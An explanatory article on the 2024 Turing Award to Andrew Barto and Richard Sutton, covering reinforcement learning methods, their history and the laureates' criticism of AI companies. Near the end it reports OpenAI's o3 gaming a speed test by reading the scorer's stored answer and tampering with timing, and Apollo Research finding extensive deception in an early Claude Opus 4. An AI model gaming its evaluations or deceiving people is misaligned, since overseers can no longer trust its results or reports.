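# The 2024 Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton

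## The award, the laureates and the problem they worked on

The A.M. Turing Award is the highest distinction in computer science. On 5 March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave the 2024 award to Andrew Barto, a retired professor at the University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst, and Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta who had been Barto's first doctoral student. ACM (2025) honoured them for "developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Google's program AlphaGo used it to beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, and companies use a form of it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. The award also drew attention to disputes over whether AI companies test their models properly before release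 and whether people should welcome AI as humanity's successor, as Sutton does.

Barto and Sutton share the $1 million prize, which Google funds. ACM picks the winners. The year in the award's name confuses people because ACM takes nominations until the year is almost over. For the 2023 award, the University of Guelph gave its researchers a deadline of 15 December 2023, with the presentation at a banquet the following June. The 2024 round presumably followed a similar calendar, which would explain why the award was announced in March 2025. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded Barto for decades, mistakenly calls it the 2025 award at the end of *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award*.

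### Learning from reward

Suppose someone has just moved to a city and must drive to a new job every morning without a map. In reinforcement learning (RL), the driver is the agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Here, each minute on the road can count as −1, so the best morning is the one whose total is closest to zero. The driver's policy is her rule for choosing a turn at each junction. The value of a junction is the total reward she can expect from there to the office if she keeps to that policy. A fast stretch of road adds only a small penalty, but the junction leading to it still has a poor value if the stretch ends in a long traffic jam.

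The problem is hard because the consequences of a decision can be delayed. A driver who loses ten minutes in a queue may have caused the delay with a turn she took long before, and she can't tell from the dashboard which turn it was. Barto called this the delayed reward problem in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with both men in Communications of the ACM. They addressed it with temporal-difference learning, their best-known method.

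Mathematicians already had a model for decisions of this kind, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (where the driver is), the actions open to her in each, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever route led there. The value of a state s under a given policy is then an average over everything that might follow:

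v(s) = E[R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …]

where R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ for the one after, and E stands for the expected, or average, total. (For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that the sum stays finite.) The aim is a policy that makes this total as large as possible.

Suppose that at the last junction she can take a bridge or a ring road. The bridge takes 10 minutes on four days out of five and 40 minutes on the fifth, an average of 16. The ring road always takes 18. Anyone who has these figures can work out, without driving either route, that the bridge is faster on average. Standard MDP theory likewise assumes that the agent knows the whole model in advance. RL allows both the environment and the rewards to be unknown, and ACM credits much of the method's wide use to how little prior knowledge it requires.

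The drawback is that the agent has to try things. If the driver's first trip over the bridge falls on a bad day and takes 40 minutes, and she always picks the route that has looked best so far, she will take the ring road from then on. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation dilemma. The agent must exploit what it has learned, but it must also explore in case something better exists. One of the simplest remedies is to usually take the action that currently looks best and occasionally try another.

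In supervised learning, a system learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, much as a driver might learn a city from a colleague who names the right turn at every junction. This was the dominant kind of machine learning when Barto and Sutton began. Philip Thomas, who now co-directs Barto's old laboratory, gives the standard example of handwritten letters in UMass Amherst's *Positive Reinforcement* (2025). People know which letters are an A and which a B, so they can correct the machine directly. His own group works on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, where no one can label the right dose beforehand and the system can learn only from the patient's resulting blood sugar.

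A supervised error has a sign, so the learner knows whether its answer was too high or too low, but a reward gives no such direction. In his essay *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* for Communications of the ACM, Barto compares a reward to the score on a film-review website. A director who gets 60 percent doesn't learn what would have made the film better, and can only make another film and see how it scores. Barto therefore thinks "trial and error" is slightly misleading and would prefer "trial-and-evaluation".

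### An unfashionable subject

The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing said in a 1947 lecture, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience." A year later he sketched a "pleasure-pain" system, which Barto thinks would have been much like modern RL if Turing had had a machine to run it on. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing proposed teaching machines by rewards and punishments, and reported some initial experiments. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote his 1954 thesis on the subject. In the late 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM built a checkers program that improved by playing against itself.

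Then progress largely stopped. By the 1970s most AI researchers were working on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and those still working on learning mostly studied learning from labelled examples. A. Harry Klopf, a scientist at the Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, objected. Biologists tended to think of living things as keeping themselves in balance, or homeostasis. Klopf thought balance was only a means to an adaptive system's real goal, which was to maximize certain quantities. He applied this to single neurons, which he took to be hedonists seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Barto remembers it as "kind of a crazy idea", since at the time researchers treated neurons as logic gates. But Klopf persuaded the Air Force to fund a project at UMass Amherst to find out whether the idea had merit.

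Barto joined that project in 1977. According to the University of Michigan's *Winning the “Nobel Prize” of computing* (2025), he became interested in neural networks (systems of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells) as an undergraduate at Michigan, through a library book by Michael Arbib. He stayed for a doctorate, which he finished in 1975, and learned about exploration and exploitation from John Holland, whose "genetic" algorithms improve solutions by mutation and selection. By then Arbib was at UMass, as one of the three professors in charge of the project that hired Barto.

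As a psychology student at Stanford, Sutton also went to the library and read what he could find on machine intelligence. He was disappointed, he recalled in *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM, because most of it was about recognising patterns, whereas animals "do things to get rewards". Klopf's work was the exception, so Sutton wrote him a letter. They had lunch, and in 1978 Sutton arrived in Amherst as a graduate student.

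Barto and Sutton had unusual freedom in their work. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded them and required only annual reports and a final report. Barto did not have to teach for five years, and the professors left the two of them, later joined by a student named Charles Anderson, almost entirely alone. They analysed Klopf's theory in detail and compared it with earlier work in psychology and AI. They discarded parts of it but kept the idea that a learner could maximise the sum of its rewards over time instead of reducing an error to zero, and that whoever or whatever gives the rewards need not know the right behaviour. They then connected this idea to MDPs and to the methods engineers already used for control problems, partly, Barto writes, to interest experts in those subjects.

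Recognition came slowly. Sutton finished his doctorate in 1984, and he and Barto published their main early papers in that decade, but other researchers rarely cited them at first. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, came out in 1998, with a larger second edition in 2018, and has more than 75,000 citations. Funding was also less steady than the funders' accounts suggest. NSF, which took over from the Air Force, describes a series of grants that sustained Barto's research long before the AI boom. But a thirty-five-year career could also include the "periods of time when I could not get funding" that Barto recalls in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, which he attributes to his refusal to switch to a more fashionable topic.

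Barto spent that career at UMass. He became an associate professor in 1982, chaired the computer science department from 2007 to 2011, supervised 27 doctoral students and retired in 2012. Sutton worked for nine years at the research laboratory of the telephone company GTE, then returned to Amherst in the mid-1990s as what he calls an "unpaid, part-time" senior research scientist. He and Barto wrote the textbook during that period. After four years at AT&T, he became a professor at the University of Alberta in 2003. From 2017 to 2023 he also worked for DeepMind, Google's AI company, and led its Edmonton laboratory until Google's parent company closed it (BetaKit, *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*). At the time of the award he was a research scientist at Keen Technologies, a start-up founded by the programmer John Carmack. He has since left to found his own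 company, Oak Lab, which aims to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

### Research cuts and the prize money

The award came while the Trump administration was cutting federal research funding. The day before, *Trump’s budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn* (Goldman, 2025) had reported on how the cuts might affect AI work at universities. Both laureates criticised the proposed cuts in an interview with the Financial Times. Barto called them "wrong and a tragedy" and thought they would remove the chance to do exploratory research like his and Sutton's early work, according to Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* (2025). Both also expected serious harm to America's scientific lead, according to heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against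 current AI developments*.

Barto made the argument at length that autumn in the *Communications of the ACM* essay. He argued that funding agencies face the driver's dilemma. Applied research exploits what people already know, while basic research explores, so an agency that funds only applied research will never find better approaches. His example was his own work. No one in 1977 could have promised the Air Force a product from it, but its applications now range from robotics to health care.

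Barto's history shows that undirected funding can bring enormous benefits after several decades. As evidence for such funding it is only suggestive, because it is a single case picked for its success. It doesn't show how often such funding succeeds, since it leaves out the odd theories the Air Force funded in 1977 that led nowhere. It does support his side on a narrower point, which is that a funder who insisted on a device or a patent within five years would have turned this project down.

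When *Communications of the ACM* asked what they would do with their halves of the $1 million prize, neither had firmly decided, but both had plans in mind that would give others the kind of freedom the two had in Amherst. Sutton said he would probably give his half to the Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded to let young scientists work on basic questions without other duties. Barto hoped to pay for graduate fellowships at UMass.

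### What the award certifies

ACM gives the Turing Award for contributions of "lasting and major technical importance to the computer field", a criterion that the University of Illinois' *Turing Award* quotes for potential nominators. Nominators must also declare whether they know of any breach of ACM's code of ethics by the candidate, but they don't have to show that the candidate's views about the future are correct.

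The award carries weight as a judgment of the science, because ACM could look back on some four decades of papers and working systems. It is a rougher guide to who did what. ACM credits many of the algorithms to Barto and Sutton "jointly and with others". Barto told *Communications of the ACM* "It's not just us" and mentioned students "who built pieces of this whole story". Sutton described the two of them as having revived an idea of Turing's.

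The simplest reason not to read the award as an endorsement of the laureates' opinions about AI's risks is that the two disagree. In a joint interview carried by the Daily Hampshire Gazette, Sutton said fears that AI threatens humanity were overblown, while Barto answered, "You have to be cognizant of potential unexpected consequences." They may not disagree by much, since Axios, which also interviewed them together, had the impression that both thought current fears exaggerated. Sutton disagrees much more with two earlier winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 award for their work on neural networks and have signed public warnings about the dangers of AI.

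Their expertise is still relevant to questions close to their work. Barto's warning that RL systems can learn to do things their designers did not expect, for example, is about the behaviour of algorithms he studied for decades. But whether humanity should welcome a successor is partly a question about values, on which the prize gives Sutton no special standing. He would probably not claim any, since he said on the day of the award that "there are no authorities in science" in *Turing Award Winner Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke* (Sutton and Linke, 2025).

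## The methods and the evidence for them

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is Barto and Sutton's method for learning when reward is delayed. The learner corrects each prediction using the one it makes a step later, without waiting for the final result. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday, a TD learner immediately raises its prediction for days like Monday, whereas a conventional learner has to store the week's data and wait for Saturday.

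The driver with the new job can do the same. At some junction she expects to reach the office in 30 minutes. Ten minutes later she is at the back of a traffic jam and expects to need another 35. The trip from the junction now looks like 45 minutes, so she can already raise her estimate from that junction by part of the 15-minute difference.

### The update rule

In symbols, the learner changes its estimate after every step as follows:

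V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate of the value of state s, s′ is the next state, and r is the reward on the way there. The factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. So r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s that includes one more step of real experience. The bracket, called the TD error, is the gap between the new estimate and the old one. The step size α (alpha) sets how much of that gap to close. For the driver, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the error is −10 − 35 + 30 = −15, and the junction's value falls from −30 to −37.5.

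A smaller example shows how credit for a reward reaches earlier states. An agent always goes from A to B to C and then stops. Its only reward is 1, which it gets on leaving C. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and let all values start at 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

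In the first episode, only the last step changes a value, raising C to 0 + 0.5(1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. In the second, B rises to 0.25 because the agent moves from B to C, which is already valued at 0.5. In the third, A rises to 0.125 because B is now valued at 0.25. With more episodes, all three approach the correct value of 1, although no reward directly follows A or B.

Sutton uses a board game to show why learning from a later prediction, as temporal-difference (TD) learning does, can work better than learning from the final outcome. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90 percent of the time. She reaches an unfamiliar position that leads to the bad one, then wins by luck. A supervised learner would rate the unfamiliar position highly because she won, while a TD learner would rate it poorly because it led to the bad position. The poor rating is probably right. Sutton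 adds that TD learning can do worse if the bad position always wins when reached from the unfamiliar one, because this violates the Markov assumption that the route to a position doesn't matter.

### Two early experiments

Sutton tested the idea on a random walk over seven states in a row, A to G. Every walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A, which counts as 0, or G, which counts as 1. The task is to predict the chance of ending at G, which is 1/6 from B, 1/3 from C, 1/2 from D, 2/3 from E and 5/6 from F.

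He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven versions of TD(λ), a method in which the number λ (lambda) controls how far back a correction reaches. At λ = 0, a correction changes only the prediction for the latest state, as in the rule above. At λ = 1, it changes the predictions for all the earlier states equally, which gives the same result as the Widrow-Hoff rule, the standard supervised method of the time.

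In one experiment, each version went through the same ten walks repeatedly until its predictions settled. The average error was lowest at λ = 0 and rose to its highest at λ = 1, the supervised rule. The journal printed a corrected graph in an *Erratum*, with a scale from 0.19 to 0.25 and a standard error of about 0.01 per point. In the other experiment, each version saw the ten walks only once. The best λ was about 0.3, because TD(0) passes credit back slowly, and the supervised rule again had the highest error.

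This was surprising because the Widrow-Hoff rule provably gives the smallest error on the training walks. But ten walks include a lot of random variation, which the rule also fits. TD(0) converges to the predictions that follow from the most likely model of the process behind the walks, and those are more accurate on new walks. The test is a small artificial problem whose Markov structure suits TD learning perfectly. It shows that the advantage is real under those conditions, but not how large it is elsewhere.

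The other experiment, on control, came earlier. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) simulated a cart on a short track with a pole hinged to its top. The controller could only push the cart, and its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track. The push that caused the failure might have come many steps before the signal.

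One part of their system chose the pushes. The other learned to predict failure and passed each change in its prediction to the first part as immediate feedback. Its rival, BOXES, was a 1960s program that divided the possible situations into boxes and, after a failure, penalised the most recent ones most. The new system kept the pole up for more than 60,000 time steps within 100 trials, while BOXES had reached 72,000 after 600 trials. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. Nine years later, in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) got the same controller to learn on a physical pole, which as far as they knew had not been done before.

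### Actors, critics and models

Researchers now call the part that chooses the actor and the part that predicts the critic. In modern actor-critic methods the critic learns by the TD rule, and the actor changes its policy like this:

θ ← θ + β δ ∇ ln π(a|s, θ)

The policy π(a|s, θ) is the probability of taking action a in state s, where θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine it. ∇ ln π is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. β is another step size, and δ is the TD error. If things went better than the critic predicted, δ is positive and the action becomes more likely next time, and if they went worse, it becomes less likely.

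This is one of the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Others replace δ with the total reward minus a baseline that represents a normal result. Without a baseline, the driver would become less inclined to repeat even her best trips, because all her rewards are negative. Say she takes the bridge and the ring road equally often and uses her average, −17, as the baseline. A good morning on the bridge scores −10, which is 7 above the baseline. With a small step size (0.05) and one adjustable preference for each route, her probability of choosing the bridge rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. A bad morning scoring −40 would instead cut it to about 0.24. She comes to favor the bridge in the long run, but single trips can change the policy sharply, and this noise is the main weakness of the approach.

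Barto and Sutton's textbook, as quoted in lecture slides from McGill University, explains that subtracting a baseline is legitimate because a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average direction of change the same. But it can greatly alter the noise. A critic that learns from its own later predictions reduces noise further, but introduces bias whenever those predictions are wrong. Ronald Williams developed the basic method, and in 2000 Sutton and three colleagues published the policy gradient theorem, which shows how to estimate the right direction from experience without a model of the environment.

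Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, adds such a model. After every real step, the agent makes an ordinary update and records the transition. Between real steps, it practises on the recorded transitions. In the A-B-C example, A, B and C have the values 0, 0 and 0.5 after one episode. If the agent now replays B to C and then A to B, B rises to 0.25 and A to 0.125. Without replay, A needed three episodes to reach 0.125. If the model is wrong, the agent practises the wrong thing. Researchers argued through the 1990s over whether methods with or without models were better. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade his side had settled on running both at once.

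### The reach of the proofs

In 1988 Sutton published the first proof that a TD method reaches the right predictions. The proof covers TD(0) and requires that the process be Markov and eventually end, and that the step size be small enough. The prediction must also be a weighted sum of features that are not redundant, such as a separate table entry for every state. The predictions then converge to the true values only on average, since individual estimates keep fluctuating when the step size is fixed.

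That theorem is about prediction. For choosing actions, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) cited the proven results for Q-learning, Chris Watkins's method, which keeps a value for each action in each state. In an MDP with unknown probabilities, Q-learning finds the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step sizes at a suitable rate. The analysis in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (1999) covers actors and critics, but the critic is again linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of features.

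Nearly all the famous systems use neural networks, which are nonlinear and have no general guarantee of convergence. TD learning can even diverge, with values growing without limit, when an agent approximates values and learns about one policy while following another. Engineers have found ways to keep training stable, but the evidence that these methods work, and that RL works at scale, is experimental.

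### Dopamine

The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys while the animals received drops of juice. Unexpected juice produced a burst of firing. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the burst followed the light, and the juice produced almost no response. If the light came on and no juice followed, firing dropped below its normal level when the juice was due.

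The TD error predicts these three results. If the juice has a reward of 1 and γ = 1, then after learning, the value just after the light is 1. The light is unexpected, so the prediction jumps from about 0 to 1 and the error is +1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and when it doesn't, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described this match in *Science* in 1997.

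Barto told Communications of the ACM that he and Sutton had no recordings of this kind when they devised the algorithm, which makes the match impressive. They had taken ideas from research on animal behaviour, so TD learning's resemblance to how animals behave is not very surprising. Sutton thinks this is the greatest exchange ever between engineering and the science of the brain.

The recordings show only that the firing resembles a TD error, and other calculations could produce similar firing. In later experiments, researchers used light to switch on dopamine neurons in rats, and the rats learned about cues they would otherwise have ignored, so the signal does seem to drive learning. But dopamine neurons also respond to other things, such as movement, and no one has shown that the brain stores values or calculates the error the way the formula does. The resemblance also does not show whether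 TD learning is the best method for a machine.

### From backgammon to chatbots

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used TD learning to train TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimated the chance of winning from a backgammon position. It improved by playing against itself. Its matches against top professionals were close, and it narrowly lost some of them, so Sutton overstated its record slightly when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that it beat the world's best players. He also described AlphaGo there as a scaled-up TD-Gammon with a new kind of search.

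AlphaGo nevertheless learned differently. DeepMind first trained it to imitate human experts, then improved its policy with policy gradients in games against itself, and trained another network to predict the winner. Sutton points out that this predictor did not use TD learning, since it "waited to see the final outcomes". He adds that AlphaZero, the successor that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games, did use TD, but DeepMind's published method also trains AlphaZero's value estimates on final results. Both programs drew on RL for self-play, value functions and the improvement of a policy from reward. Self-play goes back to Samuel's checkers program.

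Developers first train large language models (LLMs) to predict human text and later apply RL. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. The usual training algorithm, PPO, is an actor-critic method whose critic uses TD errors, so it draws fairly directly on the laureates' work. For "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, the reward often comes from an automatic check of whether the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its R1 model, is a policy gradient method with no critic and no TD learning. As a baseline, it uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same question.

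Dropping the critic brings back the problem of delayed reward. Shi, Chen and colleagues point out in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* that a model that gets only a 0 for a program that won't compile may have to try thousands of times, because the score doesn't show which line was at fault.

### Sutton's criticism of language models

Sutton doesn't regard the success of LLMs as a success for his view of intelligence. He thinks they learn what a person would say, while an RL agent learns what will happen if it does something. He told Patel that predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because it changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say. He admires the models' command of language, which surprised him, but in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) he estimated that it makes up "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

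Patel's main objection was that developers now add reinforcement learning, and that a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of solving the problem. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of each step, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

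Patel then asked why an LLM couldn't at least be the starting point. Sutton drew on his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He said that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but always has been in practice because researchers get attached to it. His favourite example is AlphaZero, which did better than AlphaGo after DeepMind removed human games from the training data.

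According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton argued in 2026 that ordinary generative AI can produce things that are novel or good, but not both at once. In his view, scientific discovery requires variation, evaluation and keeping what works, and a model that only imitates can't evaluate. He exempted systems that have some way to check their results, including AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude Code in programming.

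The exemption makes his claim much narrower than it sounds. Developers now train all the leading models with RL and give them tools to test their work, which leaves few that are "ordinary" generative AI in his sense.

It also fits poorly with his view that human text is the wrong place to start. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on an LLM that began by imitating people, yet Sutton, quoted in The Decoder, counts it among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery". The model that won Olympiad gold began the same way. Systems that learn from experience alone may eventually overtake both, as happened in Go, and it is unclear how much of the two systems' success came from RL and how much from the text. But "dead end", Patel's summary of Sutton's position, is hard to defend for any field in which a computer can check the answers.

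Neither system is very relevant to Sutton's other complaint, that LLMs stop learning when people start using them. A model can use its current conversation or saved notes, but its weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training) normally stay fixed. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far too big for anyone to teach a system everything beforehand, so the system has to keep learning while it is in use. There are partial exceptions. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the coding company Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model from its users' behaviour, but in large batches, which doesn't help someone who wants to teach a personal copy something specific.

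### OaK and Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed announced their company, Oak Lab, on 13 July 2026. In the announcement, quoted by Constantin, Sutton called today's deep learning "weak and inefficient". One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new example ruins what a network had already learned. To fix this, Sutton proposes having the system learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights hardly change. Another obstacle is that networks gradually lose their ability to learn. To address this, his group published a method in *Nature* called continual backprop, which occasionally resets a little-used unit to small random weights.

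The larger design is OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps by which the agent would build its own abstractions. The driver, for example, notices a useful feature of her situation, such as being across the river, and sets herself the task of getting there. She learns a way to do it, then learns how long it usually takes, say 16 minutes. She can then plan with "cross the river" as a single step, without thinking about every turn. In OaK the agent has to find such features and tasks without a programmer's help.

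Sutton admits that he can't build this yet, according to 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, a report on his talk in Shanghai that July. Published work supports parts of the design, but the whole design has no results to compare with those of LLMs. The hardware is not ready either. The goal is to run an agent with a trillion parameters on 20 watts, but Javed told Sequoia Capital that just storing that many parameters in present memory chips would probably take more than 20 watts.

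## The laureates' criticism of AI companies

On the day of the award, news sites reported that both laureates had accused AI companies of releasing models without proper testing. These reports drew on an interview in the Financial Times, but they quote only Barto on testing. "Releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice," he said. He added that engineers have developed ways to limit the harm their products do, and that he didn't see the AI companies using them. He also objected to the business of building huge data centres and charging for the software, calling it "not the motive that I would subscribe to", according to TechSpot. The reports quote Sutton as calling the companies' talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "hype".

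As the story spread, some news outlets blurred the two men's views. The news aggregator Techmeme, in *Turing winners Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton warn over unsafe AI deployment*, attributes Barto's sentence to both. *Latest Turing Award winners again warn of AI dangers*, by Jess Weatherbed of The Verge, has both laureates likening the companies' behaviour to "building a bridge and testing it by having people use it". TechSpot also attributes this comparison from the interview to both, while Slashdot and heise online attribute it to Barto alone. It is probably his, because it continues his point about engineering practice, which he had already made in print in 2019. TechSpot also reports that both men dismissed ChatGPT as a money-making machine that would never lead to AGI, but it quotes neither of them saying so.

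In other interviews that week, the laureates discussed whether AI threatens humanity. Sutton told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line" and that he dislikes the term "AI safety". His greatest fear was that people would make AI a scapegoat for the world's problems, and he was disappointed that fellow researchers were helping them do so. Barto disagreed with Sutton and described himself as a Luddite in their joint interview with the Associated Press, which the Philippine Daily Inquirer ran as *AI pioneers win computer science's top prize* (2025).

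That disagreement is mostly compatible with Axios's impression that both men thought current fears were exaggerated. Barto can think that people overstate the danger to humanity and also that companies are careless with their products. His optimism in the Axios interview was conditional, "assuming sufficient caution is taken", and the Financial Times interview suggests he doubted that the companies were being cautious enough.

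The laureates seem to disagree about who is responsible when a chatbot gets something wrong. Sutton told BetaKit that people should be afraid of believing the output of tools like ChatGPT, but he attributed this to "people being gullible" and not to the technology. Barto, in his bridge comparison, holds the builder responsible. In *The future of AI*, Sutton also opposes centralised control based on fear or safety, so he would be unlikely to support having a regulator enforce Barto's standard.

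They also object to AGI for different reasons. Sutton dislikes the term but expects the technology to arrive. He told BetaKit there was a one-in-four chance that someone would create human-like intelligence by 2030, and an even chance by 2040. In *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, an interview for IBM, Barto told Brodsky that he saw no use in aiming for human-level machines, which he distinguished from trying to understand how human intelligence works.

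### Barto's reasons

Barto's main technical worry is that the designer of a reward may leave something out. If the driver's only reward is −1 for each minute, her best policy includes running red lights whenever the road is clear.

Adding rewards can make an agent's behaviour worse. Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and gives the driver +3 each time she passes a certain junction near the office. If a lap around the block takes two minutes and passes that junction once, every lap earns 3 − 2 = +1. She now earns the most by circling the block for ever instead of going to work. In their textbook, the laureates warn against such bonuses. They recommend leaving the reward alone and giving the agent a better first guess at the values of states, which speeds up learning without changing the goal.

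Barto (2019), in the AI Magazine article *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the problem to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for and found that his food turned to gold. Current language models have the same fault. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. In one attempt, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and submitted that. It also interfered with the timing so that its program appeared very fast.

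Barto told Brodsky that alignment, or getting an AI system to act on people's values, is "a non-trivial problem" and added, "I don't have a prescription for it." He is interested in giving an agent several rewards instead of one, since different parts of the brain probably receive different signals. The driver might have one reward for speed and another for safety. This would make the trade-off more visible, but someone would still have to decide how many minutes saved would justify running a red light.

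He is also concerned about what an agent does while it is learning. A robot that learns by trial and error may fall and break. Designers usually avoid this by training in simulation. In the 1990s Barto's student Robert Crites trained a controller for four lifts in a ten-storey building on 60,000 hours of simulated operation, or nearly seven years. The training took four days on a workstation, and no real passengers had to wait while the controller made mistakes. In simulation it did better than the best conventional methods the group knew of, though nobody tried it in a real building.

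A simulation is useful only if it resembles the world closely enough. The textbook notes that this resemblance is especially hard to achieve where people's behaviour affects the outcome, as in education and health care.

The danger from exploration matters less for today's chatbots, whose weights are fixed, than for robots. It matters a great deal for the continually learning agents Sutton hopes to build at Oak Lab, because even thorough testing before release could miss behavior they learn later.

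### What the two men wrote together

The closing chapter of the textbook's 2018 edition is the best evidence of what Barto and Sutton both accept, because both signed it. In it they give warnings about AI more weight than Sutton's 2025 remarks would suggest, at least for agents that learn in the real world. They write that a designer who specifies a goal only through a reward can't know how well the agent will meet it until the agent has finished learning, so careful design is essential when no human can check the agent's actions or easily interrupt it. They call research on making it "acceptably safe" to put such agents into physical environments one of the field's most pressing needs.

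Barto and Sutton take control engineering as their example. Before engineers let an automatic controller fly an aircraft, they model the system, test it extensively and try to prove that the controller will remain stable. Barto and Sutton concede in the chapter that such proofs are only as good as their assumptions, but automatic control would be much less useful without them. They conclude that developers of RL have an obligation to follow the best practices of similar technologies and to extend them.

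This is close to what Barto told the Financial Times, although the textbook doesn't accuse any company of falling short. His 2019 article repeats some of the chapter's sentences almost word for word, so he may well have drafted that part. The chapter doesn't contradict Sutton's dismissal of "doomers". It describes the hazards of RL as similar to ones engineers have managed before, and predicts that the benefits of AI will outweigh the disruption. Sutton's remark about gullible users is less consistent with the chapter, since control engineers are supposed to plan for the people who will use their systems.

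The chapter is difficult to apply to chatbots, however, because the engineers' proofs require a mathematical model of the system, and nobody has one for a large language model that would support a comparable proof of safety. Companies therefore have to rely much more on testing, and whether they test enough must be judged from their records.

### Tests before release

By March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all testing their leading models for dangerous abilities and training them to refuse some requests, so Barto's charge is wrong if he meant that companies release models with no safeguards. His criticism makes more sense as a claim that the tests are too few or too hurried, or that companies give them too little weight when they could profit from a release.

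The most detailed evidence is in system cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's abilities, risks and tests. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it had given an early version to Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception in AI models. Apollo found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the underlying problem in later training. Publishing such an embarrassing result is fairly good evidence that a company is not simply advertising.

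But a company still decides which tests to run, what to publish and when. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental and said it had already tested the model. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying the model was not at the frontier. A missing card doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, but it means customers have to take the company's word for them.

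There is also some evidence that companies are rushing their tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, while some GPT-4 testers had been given six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is plausible, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but it is less persuasive for faults that nobody has yet thought to test for. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

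The companies' safety frameworks bear more directly on Barto's complaint about motives. These frameworks set out which risks would lead a company to add safeguards or delay a release. OpenAI revised its framework that same month, and it now allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would announce the change publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's safety standard depend partly on its rivals' behaviour, which would be hard to justify in bridge engineering.

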